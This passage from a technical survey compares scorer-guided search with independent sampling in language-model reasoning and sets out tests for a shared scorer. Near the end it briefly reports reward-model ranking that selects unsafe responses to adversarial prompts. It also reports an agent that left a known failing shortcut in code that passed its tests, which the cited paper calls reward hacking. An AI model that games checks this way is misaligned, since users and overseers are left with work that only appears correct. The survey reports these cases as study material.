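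Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Something similar could happen in a search if the scorer and the base policy start from the same model, as in TS-LLM, because the base policy would often make the mistakes that the scorer is least likely to detect.

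Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies (0.42) as between different Gemini models (0.40), while the correlation between a strong and a small model was only 0.07.

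Some of the correlation between the strong models may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs, each judge will appear to be wrong about 8% of the time. All three will usually appear wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they tested this on the small models, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs anyway.

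Groups of judges with less correlated errors didn't always make better decisions. Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. Similarly, a search that replaced its final scorer with a much weaker but more independent one could lose more accuracy from the scorer's weakness than it gained from its independence.

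In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

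The correct label in that study was the most common answer among 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Several models could therefore be marked wrong for giving the same defensible minority answer. Kohli found that disagreement between people explained little of the gap, but the adjustment for it was fairly coarse.

The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But forecasting errors partly depend on chance. If two forecasters correctly give each of several events a 50% chance, they are both off by 0.5 in the same direction every time, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither made a mistake. The models may well share some misjudgements, but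 the 0.77 figure doesn't show how many.

An average correlation can also hide the cases where a second scorer is useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that such averages miss signals that help only on a small, identifiable set of questions. Similarly, a final score can change the result of a search only when the surviving responses differ in quality and the search has ranked them wrongly.

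### Self-preference

Several studies have found that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. This seems especially relevant to a search in which one model both writes and scores the responses. But chance explains part of the measured preference, because a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will then often choose its own.

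Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated self-preference from confusion about the question. They measured how often a judge preferred its own answer when another model's answer was better, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. Any preference for the worse answer that remains after the replacement should come from confusion rather than self-preference.

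On one set of open-ended instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own worse answer about half the time, but it preferred other models' worse answers just as often. Gemma 2 9B preferred its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of this remained after the correction. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found that leading models did not strongly favour responses from their own family.

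Even if a model does prefer its own writing, this would do little harm in most searches, since the same base policy usually writes all the candidates. A preference that raises all their scores equally doesn't change their ranking. It would matter if the search result were compared with another model's response, or if the scorer favoured the base policy's most typical phrasing. The confusion that Roytburg and colleagues found is probably a bigger problem. A model that can't solve a question is also likely to be a poor judge of the answers, and a reliable final score matters most on those questions.

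## Measured results of guided search against independent sampling

Whether guided search beats independent sampling depends a lot on how researchers set up the comparison. Almost any extra computation improves on a single response. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves mathematics and programming results by 10–40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. But sampling many responses independently and choosing among them also beats greedy decoding. A fair test gives both methods the same amount of generated text and the same rule for choosing the final answer, and most of the comparisons below don't do both.

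### Coverage at larger sample sizes

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared step-level beam search with repeated independent sampling on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500). The base policies were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The search used two kinds of scorer, an outcome-supervised value model (OVM) and a process reward model (PRM) trained on the automatic step labels in Math-Shepherd, a public dataset. The metric was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished response.

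At a sample size of 1, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points for the PRM on GSM8K. As the sample size increased, its coverage grew more slowly. On MATH-500, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at a sample size of 4 and led by about 20 points at 32. At 32, it also led PRM-guided search by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH-500. The table shows how many points guided search gained or lost with DeepSeekMath at each difficulty level of MATH-500.

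| Scorer and sample size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| OVM, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At a sample size of 1, the search helped most on problems of medium difficulty, as Snell and colleagues had also found in 2024. At a sample size of 32, it trailed independent sampling by the most on the harder problems. The gap was larger when the training data left out the difficulty level being tested. For the OVM at level 5, for example, it grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

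"Sample size" counts finished responses, which favours the search. Each surviving prefix gets eight candidate continuations at every step, so a search that finishes 32 responses generates roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent samples. The search's early lead therefore comes from comparing a heavily selected response with an unselected one, and best-of-8 would have been a fairer comparison. At 32 responses, the search fell behind even though it generated far more text.

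Coverage is also a hard test for beam search, because the finished responses share much of their text. Suppose each independent response has a 20% chance of being correct. The chance that at least one of 32 is correct is then 99.9%. Now suppose a search raises each response's chance to 50%, but all 32 responses share the same early step and succeed or fail together. Coverage is then also 50%. Independent sampling is better in this example if an exact checker can pick out a correct response, but the search is better if one response has to be returned unchecked. The results therefore apply most directly to tasks with exact checkers, like theorem proving. They don't test a final choice by a learned scorer, though Yu and colleagues point out that coverage is an upper limit on how well any such choice can do.

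Among OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step, 77–89% of failures, depending on the model and task, happened because the scorer dropped every valid prefix at some step. The rest happened because the base policy failed to generate a valid prefix. A prefix counted as valid if at least one of 4 completions (16 for tasks other than GSM8K) reached the correct answer.

This probably attributes too many failures to the scorer when the problems are hard. If all 64 candidates had the same 1% chance of success, the 128 completions of the eight survivors would contain no correct answer 28% of the time, while the completions of the 56 rejected prefixes would almost certainly contain at least one. The analysis would count this as a scorer error, even though no candidate was better than any other.

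Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the survivors at random, weighting a candidate with score v by exp(v/T). If scores lie between 0 and 1 and T is 10, the best candidate has at most about 1.1 times the weight of the worst, so the draw is almost uniform. Yet random selection kept a valid prefix more often than taking the top eight, by 6.1 points on MATH-500 and 11.2 points on levels missing from the training data. This may be because the top eight often contained the same mistake.

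In another variant, the base policy completed each prefix once, and the same OVM scored the finished response. Selecting by this score instead of the prefix score raised the rate of keeping a valid prefix by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH-500. One completion gives a very noisy estimate of a prefix's value, so the gain could mean that the OVM was much better at judging finished text than prefixes. But the noise itself may have helped, since the nearly random draw did even better on MATH-500.

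### One scorer in one role and in both

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the choice of a final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to 23 sets of mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model (PRM) from the same family, scored them.

| Method | What the PRM's scores decide | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
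|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | Nothing | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8, by last score | The final choice | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | Every step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, best of 20 next steps | Every step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, by latest score | Every step and the final choice | 71.8% | 202 |
| Beam search, by summed scores | Every step and the final choice | 71.9% | 210 |
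| Monte Carlo tree search | Where to search, using scores of finished responses | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | Which prefix to extend | 46.0% | 652 |

No search method beat best-of-8 sampling. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as much text, respectively. The process reward model (PRM) also wasn't very good at choosing among the finished responses. At least one of the eight independent responses was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so a perfect judge would have scored 8.4 points higher than a majority vote, while the PRM scored 1.3 points higher.

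An oddly low score on one set, MMLU-STEM, pulls down the average for Monte Carlo tree search. Its accuracy there was 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, the averages would be 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8. Tree search may therefore have been slightly better on the other problems, but hardly by enough to justify the computation it requires.

Finding next steps with higher PRM scores didn't help. Raising the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 more than tripled the cost and left accuracy about the same. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that chooses the number of samples adaptively. If m is the best score so far and f the score of the next sample, the program keeps sampling as long as

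$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,f-m)\big] > c$$

where c is the cost of a sample. This rule reached 70.5% with a fixed cost and 71.4% with a cost that rose during the search. The results fit the overestimation that comes from picking the highest of many scores, but they would look similar if the first six samples usually included a step as good as any.

Greedy best-first search failed in a different way. It compares prefixes of different lengths, and a short prefix, which has had few chances to go wrong, can outrank a nearly finished solution, so the search keeps going back to the beginning. It finished a response in only 53% of cases, so most of its failures were probably searches that never finished.

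Best-of-8 uses the PRM only to choose among finished responses, while beam search also uses it to choose prefixes, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the second role. Beam search brought no measurable gain, even with more computation. The comparison can't show why, because beam search ends with a few related responses instead of eight independent ones, and no other scorer judged its output. The search may have found no better responses, or it may have found them and the PRM scored them too low. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't separate the roles either, because the PRM's scores for finished responses also steer the search.

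A cleaner comparison is possible within beam search. If the program keeps all N prefixes and continues each one once, the scores affect only the final choice among the finished answers. This is best-of-N with the same scorer. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), which uses one evaluator for both roles, includes this setting at budgets of 4, 8 and 20.

Cinquin and colleagues argue that the PRM's scores are unreliable for early steps. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the finished response was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even exact values would correlate less with correctness at earlier steps. The 0.5 is stronger evidence against the PRM, since an exact score for a finished response would have a correlation of 1. Both correlations were calculated across many problems, so they may partly reflect lower scores on harder problems, which don't help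 to choose between responses to the same problem.

A PRM for problems with images shows a similar weakness. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), greedy search guided by step scores did worst of three ways to use the PRM, and on one set of puzzles it could do worse than no search. With one base model, scoring whole solutions beat greedy search by 4–9% on two sets of puzzles, although the PRM's training labels were for individual steps.

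### Why summed scores failed in only one method

Adding up the PRM's step scores reduced best-of-8 accuracy from 72.7% to 67.6%, but beam search did as well with sums as with the latest score. The most likely reason is that sums favour longer responses, and finished responses differ in length. The sum's correlation with correctness was 0.02, compared with 0.56 for the last score.

In beam search, unfinished candidates in a round have the same number of steps, so ranking them by sum is the same as ranking them by average. Two continuations of the same prefix also share all their earlier scores, so only their latest scores affect their order. Length affects the ranking only when some candidates have finished and others haven't. This may have happened on one set of questions from Chinese college entrance exams, where summing reduced the accuracy of best-of-8 from 75.8% to 56.1% and that of beam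 search from 70.9% to 63.8%.

### Gains from value-guided search

The clearest positive result comes from *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which used the same 1.5-billion-parameter value model to choose which prefixes to continue and then to weight the votes for the final answer. The search worked on blocks of 4,096 tokens, which can contain many reasoning steps, and sampled two continuations of each surviving prefix.

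The training data for the value model came from solutions by four DeepSeek models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each solution was cut at four random points, and the smallest model completed it from each point, which gave 2.5 million completions for 45,000 problems. The value model learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, wrong or too long to finish, and its score was the probability of "correct". The score therefore estimated how likely the smallest model, which was also the base policy in the main experiment, was to reach a correct answer from that point.

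The test set was 120 problems from four high-school competitions. The paper's results table lists a budget of 256 generations for each method, but the abstract lists 64 for the same 45.7% result. The base policy solved 19.4% of the problems with a single response and 39.7% with a plain majority vote.

| Scorer | Weighted vote, independent responses | Guided search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
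| Value model (1.5B) | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model (1.5B) | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM (7B) | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

This comparison separates the two roles better than the others because the generation budget and the final rule are the same in both columns. The value model added 3.5 points when it only weighted the votes, and another 2.5 when it also guided the search, so more than half of the gain came from its role as a reward model. The gain from search is fairly uncertain because it is only about 1.5 times the combined standard deviation of the two results, but it was positive in all four competitions.

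Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which the search picked blocks at random and the value model still weighted the final vote. Search guided by the value model did better across budgets, and a mixture of the two performed roughly in between, so the prefix scores carried useful information. But when the search returned the single highest-scoring response instead of taking a vote, it did no better than ordinary best-of-N.

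The same value model was probably less useful with larger base policies. Guided search scored 5.9 points higher than a plain majority vote with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one. These comparisons also used smaller budgets (128 and 64) and don't show how much of the gain came from the weighted vote.

*KARL* applied the method to an agent in 2026. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require searching through documents, the agent answered 59.6% of questions correctly in a single attempt and 70.4% with 17 guided searches and a weighted vote. Much of this gain could come from the vote alone. A related version of the agent improved from 58.5% to 69.5% without a learned scorer, by making 20 independent attempts and then reading its own answers to write a final one. The two versions were trained differently, and their final scores differ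 by 0.9 points, or only about two questions out of 230. The guided searches also generated two candidates at every step, so the 17 searches generated roughly as many steps as 34 independent attempts.

Jin and colleagues reused the reward from their language model's reinforcement learning in best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. They report that on two sets of mathematics problems, all three methods beat a plain majority vote with the same number of finished responses, and that tree search benefited most. But beam search and tree search also generate steps that never become part of a finished response, so the methods may use different amounts of computation even when they finish the same number of responses.

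With independent sampling of 64 responses per problem, the learned reward raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.3%. The baseline was a single greedy response, so the gain includes any improvement that a plain vote among the 64 responses would have achieved. On AIME 2024, the smallest benchmark, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, a difference of one problem.

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) discards a coding agent's weak actions early, under strict time limits, using the evaluator that helped train the agent. A search like this can be worth running even if it solves no more problems than independent attempts, as long as it solves them faster.

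### What could reconcile the results

The scorer's training data probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained their value model on completions by the base policy it would guide, and Jin and colleagues trained their reward alongside the policy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on another language model's judgements of individual steps, and guiding search with it gave no measurable benefit in either study that used it. It barely improved on a plain vote for the DeepSeek models' long responses, even as a final scorer.

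More recent evidence also suggests that a scorer's training data affects how well it guides search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared differently trained scorers in the same beam search, with Qwen3-1.7B as the base policy. An OVM was competitive, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (automatically generated step labels) did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of candidates. The paper's own method, which combines step and outcome labels, beat the OVM by 4.9% in its best settings.

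Still, the texts a model is trained on may matter more than its training target. The Bradley–Terry model in Wang and colleagues' table was trained on the same collection of long solutions as the value model, but only to rank finished responses. Using it to guide the search added 1.7 points, more than using either PRM did.

The searches also differed in how strongly they selected among candidates. Yu and colleagues kept one candidate in eight at every step, for up to 30 steps on MATH-500. Over ten steps, that selects one path in about a billion. Wang and colleagues kept one in two, and their responses had at most four blocks of 4,096 tokens, so they selected at most one path in 16. Stronger selection gives a scorer's rare, large errors many more chances to determine the result. When Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions, 4,096 was best at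 every budget, and accuracy fell with smaller blocks. Keeping one candidate in two also worked better than keeping one in four or one in eight.

Light selection isn't always necessary, though. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, PRM-guided beam search became more accurate as its width increased, up to the largest width they tested, 16 candidates per step.

The rule for choosing the final answer may matter even more. A search that makes correct responses more common directly helps a vote. It helps much less when the rule returns the highest-scoring response, because a single overrated wrong response can still be chosen. After guided search, voting beat taking the highest score in both *KARL* and Wang and colleagues' experiments. For Jin and colleagues' independent samples, even a plain majority vote beat taking the highest score. Cinquin and colleagues didn't combine guided search with a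 vote, so they may have missed a benefit of guided search that a vote would have shown. With their eight independent responses, however, choosing the response with the highest last score beat a plain vote by 1.3 points.

A larger budget helps only if the search uses it to explore different ideas. Wang and colleagues got better results from dividing larger budgets among several independent search trees, each with its own vote-weighted responses, than from building one large tree. Separate trees partly restore the main advantage of independent sampling, which is that a mistake in one response doesn't spread to the others. The beam searches of Yu and colleagues put the whole budget into one tree, where a single bad selection could remove every correct path.

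Some of the gain from value-guided search may also be specific to models that write very long responses. Up to half of the base policy's responses reached the length limit, often without giving an answer. The value model counted such responses as failures, which would lead it to favour prefixes that were progressing towards an answer. Guided responses averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 without guidance. Repetition without progress is probably easier to detect than a subtle error, and a PRM that judges only whether each step is correct would not penalise such repetition.

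## Testing a shared scorer and separating its two roles

A developer has to measure whether a particular scorer works in a particular search. Published comparisons can't establish this, because the training data, selection strength and final rule all affect the result. Five tests together cover most of the ways a shared scorer fails, but each misses something that another can detect.

### Comparing a prefix with its continuations

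The consistency test needs no labels.

1. Record the scorer's output for a prefix.
2. Have the base policy finish the prefix m times.
3. Score the finished responses with the same model and average the scores.
4. Subtract this average from the prefix's score.

If a scorer is Bellman-consistent, its score for a prefix differs from the average final score of sampled continuations only by sampling noise. If the final scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 64 continuations has a standard error of 0.3/√64, or about 0.04. A gap of 0.15 at a single prefix is clear evidence of inconsistency, but a gap of 0.05 is not. Measuring the average gap over many prefixes requires fewer continuations per prefix. Four continuations from each of 400 prefixes determine it to within about 0.01.

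The test is worth running twice, once on ordinary prefixes from the base policy and once on prefixes that the search kept. Random errors in the prefix scores cancel out in the first group but not in the second, because the search tends to keep prefixes that were scored too high.

The test can't detect a scorer that is consistently wrong, such as the one that gives 0.9 to every response with the common mistake in the downloads problem. If the developer also knows which continuations are correct, the same sample splits the prefix's error into two parts:

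$$f(s)-V(s)=\big(f(s)-\mathbb{E}[f(y)\mid s]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[f(y)\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid s]\big)$$

Suppose a prefix scores 0.70, its continuations score 0.60 on average, and 45% of them are correct. The prefix score is then 0.25 too high, with 0.10 due to inconsistency between the prefix and final scores and 0.15 due to wrong final scores. Retraining the prefix scores would fix only the inconsistency.

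*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured the total error of two PRMs by completing each prefix many times and counting the correct answers. The PRMs often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker base policies and for competition problems harder than those in their training data. This is partly because a PRM receives no information about which model will finish the response.

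### Checking final scores against known answers

To test calibration, a developer collects finished responses known to be correct or incorrect, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct responses. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

Calibration error can be misleading on its own. If 60% of responses are correct, a scorer that gives every response 0.6 has no calibration error. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome, also reflects how well a scorer separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Lower is better, and the constant scorer gets 0.24. Suppose another scorer gives 0.9 to half the responses, 85% of them correct, and 0.3 to the other half, 35% of them correct. It has a better Brier score, 0.18, despite a calibration error of 0.05.

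Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that only about 100 labelled answers were enough to correct the scores of a 26-billion-parameter judge with a two-parameter curve. But the correction may not carry over to other problems. They fitted the curve used in training to answers from ordinary competition problems. On problems that the trained model mostly failed, the judge's scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

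The labels for a search should come from responses that the search returned, because a random sample contains few of the high-scoring responses that a search tends to pick. Only about ten of 1,000 random responses are in the top 1% of scores, but the winner of best-of-100 is in that top 1% in 63% of cases.

A well-calibrated scorer can still choose badly. If it gives every response the average success rate for its prompt, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell two responses to the same prompt apart. Conversely, Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search need only the right ranking. Calibration matters when a search uses the score's actual value, for instance to stop at a threshold.

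Correcting a shared scorer can also break its consistency, so that a prefix's score no longer equals the average score of the responses it leads to. Suppose a prefix scores 0.6 and leads equally often to responses that score 0.9 and 0.3. If the correction squares every score, the responses score 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, but the prefix scores 0.36. Only a straight-line correction preserves the averages, so after any other kind the developer has to refit the prefix scores.

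### Measuring how much error carries over

A third test estimates how much of a prefix's error reappears in the final score. It needs prompts with known answers.

1. For each prompt, sample several prefixes and estimate each one's value from the share of correct answers among a set of completions.
2. Subtract this value from the prefix's score to get the prefix error.
3. Sample one more completion of each prefix and subtract its reward from its score to get the final error.
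4. Subtract each prompt's average from both kinds of error, then pool the prompts and compute the correlation and the slope of final errors against prefix errors.

Step 3 uses an extra completion because, if the same lucky answer entered both calculations, it would lower both errors and create a spurious correlation. Step 4 removes offsets that all responses to a prompt share, since they don't affect the ranking.

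The slope is the share of the prefix error that carries over to the final score, which is 1 for a consistent scorer. Noise in the value estimates lowers the measured slope. If the values are near 0.5 and the real prefix errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope measured with 16 completions per prefix is only about 40% of the true slope. With 64 completions, it is about 70%.

The developer can also repeat step 3 with a different model as the final scorer. The new slope predicts how much of the search's bias would remain after the replacement. But a low slope doesn't show whether the new scorer is accurate, and the test can't detect mistakes in the known answers.

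### Widening the search under a fresh judge

When the correct answers aren't known, the developer can use a judge that played no part in the search. The developer runs the search at increasing widths and has both the shared scorer and the judge score each returned response. Converting each score to a percentile among the same scorer's or judge's scores for the base policy's ordinary responses puts the two on the same scale. A constant gap between them may only mean that one rates consistently higher than the other. If the shared scorer's ratings keep rising with width while the judge's stay level or fall, the wider search is mostly finding responses that the shared scorer overrates.

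Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, found this pattern in best-of-N. They sampled up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, removed those that a safety filter rejected and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. That score rose with the number of samples, while ratings from GPT-5-mini fell. A separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the results unsafe with one sample and 13.4% with 256. When a different reward model ranked the same responses, that share fell to 6.8%, so the problem lay largely in the ranking.

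This test misses every error that the judge shares with the scorer, such as the bias against expressions of uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models. If the developer also uses the judge to pick the best width, the judge's rating of that width will be slightly too high, so a final estimate needs new prompts.

### Removing the search role

The simplest test is an ablation. The developer replaces the guided search with independent sampling, keeps the amount of generated text and the final selection rule the same, and uses the model only to score finished responses. Any difference in accuracy comes from using the model's scores on prefixes. Wang and colleagues measured a difference of 2.5 points.

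Detecting differences of this size requires large test sets. If two methods with about 50% accuracy are each tested on a separate set of 500 problems, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 500 problems and exactly one method is correct on 10% of them, the standard error is 1.4 points.

The ablation doesn't explain a failure, but counting the correct responses among the finalists shows whether the search found none or the final scorer didn't select them. A different final scorer will help only in the second case.

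### An exact checker at the end

If an exact checker is available, it can make the final decision while the shared scorer continues to guide the search. Errors in the scorer then mostly waste computation, as they do in VGB and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but the checker can't recover a correct path that the search has dropped.

Test suites can pass incorrect programs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that passed all of a benchmark's tests. It was meant to find the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a standard library. For 2×2 matrices, it used a shortcut that fails because of rounding when the entries differ enormously in size. The correctness tests tried only one random matrix of each size, and the speed tests tried many more without checking the answers. The paper calls this reward hacking. It looks more like an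 ordinary numerical bug, although the agent that wrote the program left the shortcut in place after its own stress test reported such a failure.

The harm from such gaps depends on how rare correct programs are. If 5% of sampled programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass, one in six passing programs is wrong. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% are correct and 1% are still wrong but pass, ten in eleven passing programs are wrong. Sampling more programs doesn't change these proportions.

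Ranking the passing programs by a learned score can make returning a wrong one much more likely. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, a filter accepted 39% of candidates correctly and 1% by mistake, and the mistakes had more variable learned scores. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates returned a mistake about 2.5% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring one returned a mistake 2.3% of the time with one sample and almost always with 8,192. A random choice among passing programs is therefore safer than selecting again with the shared scorer.

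### Saving a costly check for the top candidates

A full test suite or a human review can cost much more than generating another response. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a check is worth its price. Let c_g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, c_v the cost of a check, and h(R) the chance that a candidate with score R passes. If all of these are known, the cheapest policy checks a candidate whenever h(R) is above a threshold τ, where

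$$c_v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(R)-\tau,\,0)\big]=\tau\,c_g$$

and the expected total cost is c_v/τ. Suppose a check costs 10 and a candidate costs 1. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, and the others have a 2% chance. The threshold is 0.25, so the policy checks only high-scoring candidates, at an expected cost of 40. Checking every candidate would cost about 162.

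In practice, nobody knows h in advance. In each round, the proposed algorithm generates a batch of candidates, adds them to the pool of unchecked ones, and checks those with the highest scores, stopping as soon as one passes. The budget roughly doubles from one round to the next. The expected work is at most 154 times the optimum, as long as a higher score never means a lower chance of passing.

That factor is too large to be useful as a forecast, but the algorithm performed much better in experiments. When each check counted as ten samples, the algorithm solved every problem for which any sample was correct. Fixed plans with the same average budget solved 74% of these problems in mathematics and 88% in programming. The ranking was only moderately helpful. The algorithm checked an average of 155 of 274 candidates in mathematics and 61 of 140 in programming, while a plan chosen with hindsight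 needed 46 checks in mathematics and 9 in programming.

The assumption about the ranking fails if the scorer overrates a common mistake. The top of the list then fills up with copies of that mistake, and the program has to check and reject each one. It can avoid most of these checks by grouping candidates by their final answer, or by their output on a few inputs, and checking one from each group.

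### A second learned model

If no exact checker is available, a second learned model can make the final choice, though this uses some extra memory and computation. The second model should make different errors from the first, which is more likely if the two have different origins.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested this on wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B gives repeatedly. At equal size, a verifier from another model series detected these errors better than one from the Qwen series. Within a series, larger verifiers did better, but even those with 3 billion parameters improved on a detector that used no second model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own solutions, solutions from other models in its family, and solutions from other families. A developer can compare candidates for the role in the same three settings.

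In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by a GPT-5.5 agent at command-line tasks. Gemini rates attempts in pairs on a 20-level scale. Each score is the average of the 20 levels weighted by their probabilities, which avoids most ties. Gemini repeats each rating eight times for each of three criteria. The chosen attempts succeeded on 86.5% of the 89 tasks, compared with 83.1% for a single attempt, a gain of three tasks. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 92.1%.

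On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the same judge raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%. The candidates came from three models, and the best model alone reached 76.8%, so the gain over using that model was 1.4 points.

Repeating a rating takes fewer resources than using a second model, but it is a limited substitute. Going from one rating to 16 raised the judge's accuracy on pairs of attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues note that repetition reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged.

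They also use the score to measure progress on unfinished attempts. The rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. A true value has to fall to 0 by the end of a failed attempt, so this score seems to measure mostly how much work the agent has done. It may work well as a final score but poorly in a search that compares attempts of different lengths.

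### Voting

A majority vote needs no final scorer, and a weighted vote limits the effect of any one score. With many samples, a weighted vote returns the answer with the highest product of frequency and average weight. Suppose 10% of responses give the correct answer and 15% give the same wrong one. A majority vote converges on the wrong answer, but a weighted vote converges on the correct one if the average weight of the correct responses is more than 1.5 times that of the responses giving the wrong answer.

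*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compared making more attempts with verifying existing ones on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. A plain vote among eight attempts by GLM-4.5 was right 35.7% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised accuracy to 40.8% and used about 560 more search calls. Weighting the original eight votes with a verifier raised it to 45% and used about 100 more calls than the plain eight-attempt vote.

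The verifier was the same language model with different instructions and its own access to the web. It worked well because checking an answer took about 18 calls, while finding one took 75. New evidence can therefore make a final judgement more independent, even when the same model makes it.

Voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out most open-ended writing. It also helps little when correct answers are rare. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that on BrowseComp-Plus, a majority vote over four attempts was right 49.5% of the time, the same as a single attempt, and hardly improved with more attempts.

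### Judgements based on evidence

FINEVERIFY splits a question into separate requirements and checks every candidate answer for evidence on each one. It scores a candidate by the share of requirements that the evidence supports. With 16 attempts, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 70.0%, while selection by a single overall score levelled off or improved only slowly. With four attempts the advantage was small, at 60.5% compared with 59.5% for choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence. Missing evidence has to count against an answer, because accuracy with four attempts fell from 60.5% to 50.5% when Zhao and colleagues treated "not found" as "supported".

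Agent-as-a-Verifier applies the idea to agents that change files and run programs. One language-model role extracts the claims behind an attempt, and another turns the task's requirements into checks without seeing the attempt. Other roles criticise the checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, so no language model can directly pass an attempt.

On 89 command-line tasks with five recorded attempts each, the system received credit for 80, compared with 74 for the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues using the same language model. Choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have solved 86. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct. Verdicts in a few categories tie more often than fine-grained scores do, and a real system would have to pick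 one attempt.

The six avoidable failures had causes that evidence can't fix. In two, the checks relied on files the agent itself had produced. In two others, an overly literal reading of the task led the system to reject the only correct attempt. In the last two, the decisive checks could not run.

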